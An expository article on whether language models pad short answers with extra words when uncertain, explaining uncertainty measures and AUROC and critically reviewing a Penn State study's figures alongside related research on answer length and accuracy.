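# Verbosity as compensation for uncertainty in language model answers

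## Length, uncertainty and how each is measured

Verbosity compensation is a pattern in which a language model that is unsure of an answer uses more words than the question needs instead of committing to a short answer. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024), which coined the term, gives the example of a question about what costumes the teenagers in a story have to wear. The correct answer is "bunny costumes", but a model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit". A vague answer, invented here for comparison, would be "The teenagers wear various outfits that suit the occasion", which is hard to fault but useless.

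Enumeration means listing several candidate answers instead of choosing one. Vague answers often contain hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken commitment, such as "maybe" or "it is possible that". An answer counts as verbose only if the person asking had told the model to be brief and a reader could shorten the answer without losing meaning. The list of animals doesn't meet this definition, because dropping two of the three changes what it means, but Zhang and colleagues still count it as verbose. Whether the list is also wrong depends on the grader, the rule or model that decides if an answer is correct. The list would pass a grader that accepts the right animal anywhere in the text, but fail one that requires an exact match.

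### What it means to call a model unsure

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the model might then give "the" a probability of 0.77. The model answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, after "Charles" is added, to "Darwin".

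A language model produces text whether its probabilities are concentrated on one token or spread almost evenly over many, so fluent wording is not evidence of a settled answer. Uncertainty is how widely the model spreads probability over possible answers. A common measure is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible answer and the sum runs over all of them. If a model gives "bunny" a probability of 0.90 and "pig" and "donkey" 0.05 each, the entropy is about 0.39. If it gives each of them a third, the entropy is about 1.10, the highest value possible with three options. Calling the model unsure describes this distribution and does not imply that it feels doubt.

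In that definition, "different" refers to meaning rather than wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three strings of tokens but one answer. A model can be quite sure of the city and still divide its probability among phrasings. Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers have to estimate uncertainty, which they do in several ways.

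Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model that generated it, averaged over tokens. Higher perplexity means more uncertainty. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had picked each token from four equally likely ones. Averaging matters in studies of length because the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with each added token. A score based on that product would rate long answers as more uncertain just because they are long. Farquhar and colleagues average for this reason, but concede that the practice has little theoretical justification.

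Researchers can measure uncertainty without access to the model's probabilities by asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question, grouped the ones that imply each other, and computed the entropy over the groups. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib answers KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D on another.

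Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states, in words or as a number, when someone asks for it. It takes little compute to collect but is sometimes missing. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) obtained a readable value from GPT-4.1 mini on only 39 of 50 graduate-level science questions. On those 39, it tracked correctness no better than agreement between samples did. Since these measures can rank the same answers differently, any finding that "unsure models write more" needs to be reported with the measure used.

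### Sure and wrong

Uncertainty and error overlap, but a model can have low uncertainty and still be wrong. Ding's main experiment used 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on four-option science questions. For 77% of the entries in the data, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Some of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions, so the figure does not carry over directly to open questions.

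Open questions show the same pattern in milder form. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three small models about financial data and sampled each answer eight more times. The samples from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B were unanimous for 82% of its answers, and 19% of its answers were both unanimous and wrong. About 30% of its answers were wrong overall, so nearly two thirds of its mistakes showed no disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B made more mistakes overall, but only 5% of its answers were both unanimous and wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for the extreme case, in which the model's main answer and fifteen random samples all mean the same thing and are all incorrect.

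If an answer grows longer because the model is unsure, its length can at best reveal the mistakes that come with uncertainty. Checking length could miss confident errors, because a model that has learned a common misconception may state it in two words every time.

### Answer length and trace length

Before answering, many current models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work towards the final answer. Trace length is the number of tokens or characters in that text. Answer length is the length of the text the user asked for and reads.

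A reasoning trace and the final answer can differ greatly in length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, allowed models up to 32,768 tokens per response on tests that included multiple-choice questions. On such a question, the trace can run to thousands of tokens while the final answer is still one letter. A trace may also be longer simply because a hard problem takes more steps to solve, which would not explain padding in an answer that needs only two words. Evidence about traces therefore does not settle whether models compensate for uncertainty with longer answers.

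### Scoring a warning signal

To judge whether length separates wrong answers from right ones, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

Suppose a model gives two right answers, of 2 and 9 words, and two wrong answers, of 6 and 14 words, and the uncertainty score is just the word count. That makes four pairs to compare:

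| | Right answer, 2 words | Right answer, 9 words |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answer, 6 words** | wrong answer is longer | right answer is longer |
| **Wrong answer, 14 words** | wrong answer is longer | wrong answer is longer |

The wrong answer is longer in three pairs out of four, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1, while a value below 0.5 means here that wrong answers tend to be shorter. AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so the result would still be 0.75 if the longest answer had 400 words instead of 14.

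AUROC does not supply a cut-off, and choosing one means trading missed errors against false alarms. A rule that flags every answer over five words catches both wrong answers but also flags a right one. Raising the cut-off to ten words avoids flagging the right answer but misses the 6-word wrong one. For a sense of scale, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.79 over thirty combinations of tasks and older models, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

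### The comparison with people

Zhang and colleagues chose the name "verbosity compensation" because the behavior reminded them of how people hesitate when uncertain. Their sources on the human behavior are a chapter on linguistic complexity and a textbook on communication disorders. Psychology has more direct evidence, but it only partly fits the comparison.

People give coarser answers when they doubt the precise one. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, asked 40 students 40 questions with numerical answers, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. The students answered each question twice, once with a narrow interval (two years, for the Wall) and once with a wide one (ten years). Then they imagined themselves as expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to submit. They chose the wide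 one 59% of the time. The narrow answers they submitted were right 50% of the time. When they submitted the wide answer, it was right 67% of the time, and the narrow one would have been right only 21% of the time. In a second experiment, 32 other students also rated their confidence, and confidence in the narrow answer was the strongest predictor of which answer they submitted.

The human counterpart to enumeration is the "plurality option", in which people control how many alternatives an answer contains, studied by Luna, Higham and Martin-Luengo (2011) in *Regulation of Memory Accuracy with Multiple Answers*. But people limit how vague their answers get. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, a follow-up to the interval experiments, found that a model of their choices must also include a minimum level of informativeness. The sentence about "various outfits" would probably fall below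 that minimum.

*Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* (Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues, 2025) examines hesitation in speech. Fifty Turkish-speaking participants thought aloud while answering 40 general-knowledge questions, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers counted disfluencies such as "um", silent pauses, repetitions and false starts. More disfluency was associated with lower confidence, but the effect was small, about 0.08 of a point for each standard deviation. Disfluency did not predict whether the answer was right.

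The human evidence links doubt to coarse and halting answers, but it doesn't show that doubtful people talk for longer. A ten-year interval takes no more words than a two-year interval, and Yılmaz and colleagues counted disfluencies per hundred words, which removes total length from the measure. Evidence linking doubt to long answers has to come from experiments on models.

### What the name claims

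The idea of verbosity compensation combines three claims that experiments can test separately: models write more when they are uncertain, longer answers are less accurate, and users can treat length as a warning.

A link between length and uncertainty does not establish a link between length and accuracy, even though unsure answers are more often wrong. When both correlations are weak, length and accuracy can still be unrelated. In the experiment on hesitation, for example, disfluency was associated with low confidence, and participants with higher confidence tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41), yet disfluency had no detectable relation to accuracy.

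Length can be a poor warning of error even when long answers are less accurate than short ones. For example, a model might give equal numbers of long and short answers, with 40% of the long ones and 60% of the short ones correct. Despite this gap of 20 percentage points, predicting errors only from whether an answer is long or short gives an AUROC of 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. A user who discarded every long answer would lose 40 correct answers for every 60 wrong ones avoided.

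"Compensation" goes further than any of these claims. *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Snigdha Sarathi Das and Zhang, 2025), the published version of the study, describes models as "compensating with excessive words". This implies that uncertainty causes the extra length and that the length partly makes up for the missing answer. A correlation on its own supports neither claim. Difficult questions could produce uncertainty and also call for longer answers, without either affecting the other.

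Even if uncertainty causes the length, the extra words may be a by-product. When no informative token has a high probability, the model may sample a safe opening such as "The", and grammar then requires the sentence to continue. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which does not involve compensation. Psychologists have a similar dispute about "um". Clark and Fox Tree (2002) treat it as a signal that a speaker uses to communicate something to a listener, while others consider it a side effect of low confidence.

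"Compensation" fairly describes what the students did with their intervals. Widening them raised accuracy from 21% to 67% on the questions where they did so, and the students knew they were giving up precision. To show that a language model compensates in the same way, an experimenter would have to change its uncertainty and measure the length of its answers, then change the length on the same questions and measure accuracy. The experimenter would also need to show that the extra words gain something, such as a better chance that a list includes the correct answer.

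## The Penn State study of answers that should have been short

Zhang and colleagues at Penn State gave 14 language models questions whose correct answers are a few words long. They told the models to reply with a single phrase, then compared the short replies with the longer ones. A preprint appeared in 2024 and a revised version in November 2025. The two versions use different methods to detect verbose replies and report different gaps in accuracy between short and verbose replies. Some of the headline figures do not match the underlying tables.

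### Questions, prompt and models

The models come from six families: GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini and Gemma (both Google), Llama (Meta) and Mistral. The newest are from mid-2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In four of the five datasets, the model has to find the answer in a text supplied with the question:

- Qasper asks about research papers on language processing, which average about 4,100 words.
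- LongBench, as used here, mixes three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. The texts average about 9,500 words.
- NarrativeQA asks about whole books and film scripts, averaging about 70,300 words.
- NQ30 places the passage containing the answer in the middle of 30 documents, where models tend to overlook it.

The fifth dataset adapts MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The options serve only as hints, and the model has to write out its answer.

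The researchers removed yes/no questions and chose material that models often get wrong, because they could not study uncertainty in a model that was certain of every answer. The frequencies below therefore apply to hard questions rather than everyday use. For the preprint, they kept only questions with reference answers of one to three words, which left 500 questions each from Qasper, NarrativeQA and MMLU, 449 from LongBench and 410 from NQ30.

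The prompt contains several instructions to be brief. The model must answer with "a single phrase rather than a sentence" and must not repeat the question or explain its answer. The preprint's prompt also includes the line "Please answer in 3 words", which is missing from the published version.

When a text exceeded a model's input limit, the researchers kept the beginning and cut the rest. Several of the models could accept about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. On NarrativeQA, those models received less than a tenth of an average text, so the answers to some questions were probably in the part that was cut.

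### The recall gap

Zhang and colleagues score each answer by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "bunny costumes", then "bunny outfits" has a recall of 0.5 and "Pig, donkey, rabbit" a recall of 0. "The teenagers wear bunny costumes" has a recall of 1, because recall ignores surplus words. The researchers chose recall so that answers would not lose points for being long. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can get a high recall by listing wrong answers alongside the right one.

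The recall gap, Δ, is the average recall of concise answers minus the average recall of verbose ones. If *V* is 1 for a verbose answer and 0 for a concise one, then

Δ = Σ(1 − *V*) · recall / Σ(1 − *V*) − Σ*V* · recall / Σ*V*

where each sum runs over all the questions in a dataset. Suppose a model gives four concise answers with recalls of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and two verbose answers with recalls of 1 and 0. The concise answers average 0.75 and the verbose ones 0.50, so Δ is 0.25, or 25 points. A positive gap means that verbose answers did worse.

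A model that scores close to zero on everything cannot show a large gap. To compare models of different strength, the researchers also divide Δ by the model's average recall over all its answers. In the example that average is 4/6, or about 0.67, so the relative gap, δ, is 0.375.

Zhang and colleagues treat a gap of zero as the ideal because they think length and accuracy should be independent, which is debatable. If a model writes more when it is unsure, and is also more often wrong when it is unsure, a positive gap is to be expected and could help someone decide which answers to check.

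### Five forms of verbosity

The researchers read the verbose answers from six combinations of model and dataset and sorted them into five forms. Their examples are:

| Form | Question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
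| Enumeration | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Extra detail | Which NFL player holds the record for the 40-yard dash? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur in …? | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore" (with the quotation marks) |

Only ambiguity and enumeration clearly avoid committing to an answer. "Pistacia has more species" and "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" are definite but wrong claims with a few extra words. The researchers sorted only verbose answers with incomplete recall, so all five examples are wrong. Their categories therefore don't show what correct verbose answers look like, or whether enumeration is more common among wrong answers than right ones.

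The forms of verbosity varied widely between models and datasets. Gemini 1.5 Flash most often repeated the question on MMLU (67.86% of the classified answers) but most often enumerated on Qasper (47.62%). Llama-3-70B most often added extra detail on Qasper (32.87%). The form a model's verbosity takes thus depends partly on the kind of question, which makes it hard to attribute all five forms to a single response to uncertainty.

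### Two ways to detect a verbose answer

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues count any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. They inspected 30 samples from each dataset and judged that every longer answer could be shortened. The rule is easy to reproduce but crude. It counts "It is very large" as verbose because it is one token over the limit, and it would count a vague three-word answer as concise.

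The published version uses a language model instead of the rule. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a definition and examples of verbosity, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. The verdicts matched the researchers' hand labels on 93 of 100 samples. If a third of the samples were verbose, a detector that called everything concise would match on 67.

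A detector that is given the reference answer may be influenced by whether the answer it is judging is right. Every word of a wrong answer is surplus when compared with the reference, so GPT-3.5 might label it verbose more readily than a correct answer of the same length. That would artificially widen the recall gap. The 93% agreement doesn't rule this out, because the seven mismatches may have been mostly wrong answers. A user who wants a warning also has no reference answer to give the detector.

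### How often the answers were verbose

Every model gave some verbose answers on every dataset, and overall about a third of the answers were verbose. The table gives the percentages for three of the models:

| Model | Qasper | LongBench | NarrativeQA | NQ30 | MMLU | Printed mean | Recalculated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 13.84 | 10.03 | 27.20 | 5.85 | 11.20 | 13.62 | 13.62 |
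| GPT-4o | 31.79 | 20.99 | 50.40 | 28.78 | 15.00 | 29.39 | 29.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.81 | 58.95 | 14.20 or 41.40 | 46.59 | 57.40 | 74.19 | 48.19 or 53.63 |

The best-known figure, that "GPT-4" is verbose 50.40% of the time, is GPT-4o's result on NarrativeQA alone. GPT-4o's average over the five datasets is 29.39%.

Mistral-7B's reported average of 74.19% cannot be right, because it exceeds every entry in the row. The study prints two values for Mistral-7B on NarrativeQA, 14.20% and 41.40%, which give averages of 48.19% and 53.63%. An average of 74.19% would require a NarrativeQA value of 144.20%, so this is probably a typing error. The error also inflates the reported average for the seven open models, which falls from 39.80% to about 37% if the NarrativeQA value is 41.40%. The seven closed models average 28.96%.

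The verbosity frequencies are identical in the preprint and the published version, although the detector changed. Two detectors that work so differently would hardly give the same results to two decimal places for 14 models on five datasets, so the old frequencies were almost certainly carried over. The recall figures support this. A model's overall recall is a weighted average of its recall on concise and verbose answers, so the share of verbose answers can be calculated from these figures. For Mistral-7B on Qasper, the preprint's recall figures imply that 64% of answers were verbose, which matches the printed 63.81%. The published recall figures imply about 37%, and they imply a lower share than the printed one for 13 of the 14 models on Qasper.

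The reported frequencies therefore show how often an answer exceeded three tokens, and the excess was usually small. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues counted 207 tokens beyond the third in GPT-4o's Qasper answers. With roughly 159 verbose answers, that averages about 1.3 extra tokens each. The average for Mistral-7B was about 2.1. A typical verbose answer had four to six tokens.

### How much less accurate the verbose answers were

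Verbose answers had lower recall on average in every dataset, in both versions of the study:

| Dataset | Average gap, preprint | Average gap, published version |
|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 20.34 | 13.48 |
| LongBench | 8.65 | 6.17 |
| NarrativeQA | 9.37 | 4.36 |
| NQ30 | 9.32 | 7.69 |
| MMLU | 12.69 | 10.90 |
| All | 12.07 | 8.57 |

One of the largest gaps was Llama-3-70B's on Qasper. In the published version, its concise answers had a recall of 52.86 and its verbose answers 28.74. The difference is 24.12 points, although the introduction gives it as 24.72. In the preprint it was 27.61.

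It is unknown how much of the fall from 12.07 to 8.57 is due to the new detector, because the answers, the questions or the scoring must also have changed. A detector only sorts answers into two groups, so it cannot alter a model's average recall over all its answers. Yet the overall recall of Mixtral-8x7B on LongBench dropped from 39.93 to 3.40, and that of Gemini 1.5 Flash on NarrativeQA dropped from 39.80 to 1.98. The published version also describes samples of 600 questions per dataset instead of 500 or fewer.

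Verbose answers did better in nine of the 69 combinations of model and dataset with a published gap:

- on NarrativeQA, Gemini 1.0 Pro (by 9.96 points), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5.52) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (5.47)
- on LongBench, Claude 3 Haiku (4.86) and Mixtral-8x7B (3.61)
- on MMLU, Gemma-7B (2.93) and Claude 3 Haiku (2.55)
- on Qasper, Gemma-7B (1.52)
- on NQ30, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.50)

Six of the nine also favored verbose answers in the preprint, but individual results like these are noisy. Most answers to such short questions are either fully right or fully wrong, so recall has a standard deviation of perhaps 45 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about 140 verbose and 360 concise answers on NarrativeQA, which makes the standard error of the gap about 4.5 points. A reversal of 5.52 points could easily be chance. The average over all models and datasets is much more reliable than any single entry.

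Verbosity is a weak sign that an answer is wrong, even when verbose answers score much lower than concise ones. In the preprint, GPT-4o's concise answers on Qasper had a recall of 70.22, and its verbose answers had a recall of 43.90. If we treat recall as the probability that an answer is correct, using verbosity to predict wrong answers gives an AUROC of about 0.62. With the average gap of 12 points and a third of answers verbose, the AUROC is about 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

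### Longer reasoning, trip plans and other prompts

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the pattern in longer texts. They asked models to reason step by step on about 100 questions each from Qasper and MMLU, with each step under ten tokens. A response counted as verbose if any step went over the limit. GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall was 24.54 points lower for verbose responses on MMLU and 21.24 points lower on Qasper. For Gemma-2-9B, the gaps were 10.62 and 13.09 points. With so few questions, gaps of 10 to 13 points could be due to chance.

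In a trip-planning test, two Llama-3 models had to put a list of cities into a workable order, again with short steps. The smaller Llama-3-8B broke the limit in 51.49% of 500 plans, and the larger Llama-3-70B in 12.87%. Llama-3-8B scored 15.18 on concise plans and 3.62 on verbose ones, while Llama-3-70B scored 21.81 and 4.87.

The "any step" rule is a problem for both tests because a response with more steps has more chances to exceed the limit. If each step has a 5% chance of running over, a five-step response counts as verbose 23% of the time and a ten-step response 40% of the time. Trips with more cities need more steps and are also harder to plan, so a gap could appear even if long steps had nothing to do with errors. The step-by-step test also measures the length of reasoning, not of answers.

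Changing the prompt did not remove the gap between concise and verbose answers. With Llama-3-8B, the gap was 13.57 points on MMLU and 4.39 on Qasper under the original prompt, and 11.71 and 6.11 under a shorter instruction to use a single phrase. The loosest wording, "Answer as concise as possible", produced the largest gaps (17.78 and 9.73 points) but also the highest recall. On Qasper, even the verbose answers to the loose prompt had higher recall (60.44) than the concise answers to the original prompt (58.99). A strict instruction to be brief may therefore lower recall by itself, whether or not the answer is concise.

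These prompt results come from the preprint and do not use the new detector. Llama-3-8B's gap on Qasper shrank to 0.85 points in the published version's main results, but the prompt comparison still lists it as 4.39.

### Whether stronger models show a smaller gap

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap "does not naturally diminish" as models improve. They correlated the relative gap with two measures of capability: a model's rating on a public leaderboard, where people choose between two answers, and the logarithm of its input limit.

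| Dataset | Correlation with input limit | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | −0.61 | −0.33 |
| LongBench | −0.53 | −0.34 |
| Qasper | −0.26 | 0.09 |
| NQ30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| MMLU | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Each correlation rests on 14 points, one per model, so it must reach about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. None of the correlations with rating comes close. The −0.34 on LongBench is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation (about −0.74) to a weak positive one (about 0.23). The data are therefore too few to tell whether the gap shrinks or persists as capability rises. The correlations are the same in both versions of the study, although the gaps changed.

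The correlation of −0.61 with input limit on NarrativeQA is the clearest, and truncation of the texts could explain it simply. A model with a small limit receives only the start of a book, so it can answer some questions briefly and correctly but has to guess or write something vague on others. A model that receives the whole book has fewer questions it can't answer from the text, so its gap is smaller. The longer limit would then help by giving the model the information it needs, without changing how it behaves when unsure.

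### Cutting answers off after four tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the extra words contribute anything by keeping only the first four tokens of each verbose answer Llama-3-8B gave on Qasper. Recall fell from 44.93% to 43.13%. They conclude that if the correct answer isn't in the first four tokens, the model is unlikely to produce it later.

This counts against a literal reading of "compensation". If the model were adding words to improve its chance of including the right answer, removing them should have lowered recall by more than 1.8 points. But many verbose answers may have been only a token or two over the three-token limit, so the cut may have removed little or nothing from them. The test also can't show that extra words do harm, because deleting words can never raise recall. An answer that starts correctly and then contradicts itself scores the same before and after the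 cut.

### Whether hard questions explain the gap

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison cannot rule out that harder questions cause both longer answers and more errors, because each model's concise and verbose answers are to different questions. One of their checks suggests that the type of question affects verbosity. Llama-3-8B was verbose on 45.83% of Qasper questions involving numbers and on 52.63% of the others. The researchers attribute the difference to the narrower range of possible answers when a number is required.

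To deal with the problem, Zhang and colleagues pooled all 14 models' answers to the same questions. Verbose answers still had lower recall than concise ones, by 16.22 points on Qasper, 13.62 on MMLU, 8.45 on NQ30, 6.42 on NarrativeQA and 6.10 on LongBench.

Pooling does not remove the effect of difficulty, though. Hard questions still supply most of the verbose answers and easy questions most of the concise ones. In the following invented example, verbose and concise answers are equally accurate on questions of the same difficulty:

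| | Concise answers correct | Verbose answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard questions | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All questions pooled | 78 of 100 (78%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

The pooled gap is 36 points, all of it due to difficulty. Pooling models adds another possible common cause, since a weak model may be both wordy and inaccurate. The counts are also hard to interpret, because on Qasper they add up to 2,661 answers, 15% of them verbose, but the same analysis gives a verbose share of 32.46%.

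A better test would be to ask one model the same question many times and compare its long and short answers. Researchers have done this for reasoning, where the text is much longer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) took ten responses per question and labelled a question easy if all ten were right, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. Incorrect responses were longer in all four combinations of model and dataset. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because a model might write more when it detects that a question is hard, or the longer response might itself introduce mistakes.

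With 128 responses per problem, *Re²* (2026) found that longer reasoning was less accurate even within individual problems. Difficulty cannot explain that result, because it is the same for every response to a problem. The paper proposes that some attempts start badly, which both makes the model write more and leaves it unlikely to recover. For most incorrect responses, accuracy dropped markedly when the model continued from just the first 20% of the text.

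*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each response's length with the average length of correct responses to the same question and found a less regular pattern. Accuracy on questions the model sometimes got right was highest near that average or slightly below it, and fell for much shorter or much longer responses. Length made almost no difference on easy questions, and accuracy on the hardest ones was low at every length.

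These results suggest that difficulty is not the only link between length and error in reasoning, but they can't be extended to a five-token answer that should have had two. For short answers, difficulty could explain most of the gap in the Penn State data, and nobody appears to have tested whether it does by asking the same question repeatedly.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the Penn State design on models from 2025 or 2026, but newer work covers parts of it and shows that models still use more words than they need. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) tested 12 models on five datasets and found that answers were often much longer than necessary. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) used prompts for which a short reply is best. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, was the least verbose, ahead of newer models such as GPT-5. It also had the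 third-lowest average frequency in the Penn State study, at 23.74%. Across 57 models, newer ones tended to be slightly more verbose (a correlation of 0.21). Many models added context, qualifiers or restatements even when a short answer was enough, so extra words alone are not a sign of doubt.

Evidence on accuracy is mixed. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that performance fell as responses grew longer on five of six tasks. The suggested reason is specific to conversations, where long responses contain more assumptions, which can confuse the model in later turns.

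The closest test on recent models found almost no relationship between length and correctness. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models saw only the question and its options, correct responses were slightly longer than incorrect ones, with medians of 280 and 256 tokens. Using length to identify wrong answers would give an AUROC of about 0.48. When each model also received a report of relevant medical evidence, the medians were 660 and 668 tokens and the AUROC was 0.50. However, the models had no instruction to be brief, and a 280-token response to a multiple-choice question is mostly explanation. Total length is therefore a poor sign of error in that setting, but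 the study does not test whether a model is more likely to be wrong when it is asked for a phrase and gives more.

Comparing different models can reverse the pattern. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers to legal research questions tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The likely reason is that more capable models happened to write more, since GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score with one of the shortest average answers, about 990 words. In comparisons between questions, differences in difficulty can instead make long answers look worse.

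## Uncertainty inside verbose answers and what replacing them achieves

If models use extra words to compensate for uncertainty, their longer answers should be more uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in the four models they checked and traced the extra words to the first token of the answer. They then tried passing verbose answers to a second model.

### Two measures of uncertainty

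Perplexity requires the probability of every token, which researchers can read from an open model but often can't get from a closed one. Zhang and colleagues used it for three open models: Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-8B. For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

perplexity = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · …)^(−1/*T*)

*Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) describes perplexity as the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. If two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 follow it, the perplexity drops to 1.35, even though the first token is just as uncertain.

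For the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team measured how much repeated answers to the same question disagree. They ran LM-Polygraph, a software toolkit that *LM-Polygraph* (2023) describes, and chose a score from *Generating with Confidence* (2023) called the sum of eigenvalues. It takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers to one question.
2. Have a smaller language model estimate how strongly each answer implies each of the others, and turn the estimates into a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair.
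3. Put the similarities in a matrix *W* and the sum of each row in a diagonal matrix *D*, then compute *L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *W* *D*^(−1/2), where *I* is the identity matrix.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ of *L*, which are numbers that summarize its structure, and add up max(0, 1 − λ).

Each group of answers with no similarity to the rest produces one eigenvalue of zero, which adds 1 to the score. Ten answers with the same meaning score 1, and ten unrelated answers score 10. Partial similarity gives values in between, so two answers with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.33. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) describes the score as a continuous version of counting distinct meanings.

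The score resembles a count, so it does not reflect how evenly the answers split. Ten answers score 2 whether they split five to five or nine to one, although the entropy is about 0.69 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. The score also describes a set of samples, whereas perplexity describes a single answer. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open models can therefore agree in direction but not in size.

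### Uncertainty by answer length

Zhang and colleagues grouped the answers by length and averaged the uncertainty in each group. Uncertainty rose with length in all four models, with a sharp increase at around three tokens. In the preprint, the prompt limited answers to three words, which was also the length of the longest reference answer, so the sharp increase comes roughly where answers start to exceed that limit.

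The increase in perplexity is unlikely to be a side effect of averaging over more tokens, because long answers often contain tokens that are easy to predict. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives an extreme example, where a question about Obama is answered with "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". Llama-3-8B gave the tokens of "Harry Potter" probabilities near zero, but once they were in place, the rest of the title was almost certain. Such tokens lower a long answer's perplexity, yet the long answers in the Penn State data still had higher perplexity.

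The evidence is narrower than the abstract suggests, covering four of the 14 models. The abstract also reports higher uncertainty "across all five datasets", but the chart shows only the average, so a reader can't check whether the pattern held in each. Hard questions could also explain the higher uncertainty, as they could the recall gap.

### How an uncertain first token could lengthen an answer

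Zhang and colleagues explain the link through the first token: an unsure model picks a safe but uninformative opening, and grammar then forces it to continue. They illustrate this with answers from Llama-3-8B to questions about research papers in Qasper. One question asked for the average length of the sentences in a dataset. The reference answer is 15.5, and the model wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". Another asked how many people a study used to measure user satisfaction, and the model correctly wrote "34,432 users". The five most likely first tokens were:

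| First token, verbose answer | Probability | First token, concise answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.478 | 34 | 0.980 |
| quotation mark | 0.290 | quotation mark | 0.008 |
| 15 | 0.176 | Thirty | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.035 | Total | 0.004 |
| average | 0.021 | Cor | 0.001 |

Entropy puts a number on the difference. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The five tokens of the verbose answer contribute

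0.509 + 0.518 + 0.441 + 0.168 + 0.117 ≈ 1.75 bits

and those of the concise answer contribute

0.029 + 0.058 + 0.048 + 0.032 + 0.011 ≈ 0.18 bits.

The maximum entropy for five tokens is 2.32 bits. An entropy of 1.75 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 3.4 equally likely tokens, and 0.18 bits to choosing among 1.1. Each set of five probabilities adds to 1, so the team apparently left out all other tokens and rescaled these five. The entropy over the model's whole vocabulary would be higher.

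After "Average", the model could hardly stop before completing a phrase. If it had started with "15", it could have finished within a few tokens.

### Doubt about wording or about the answer

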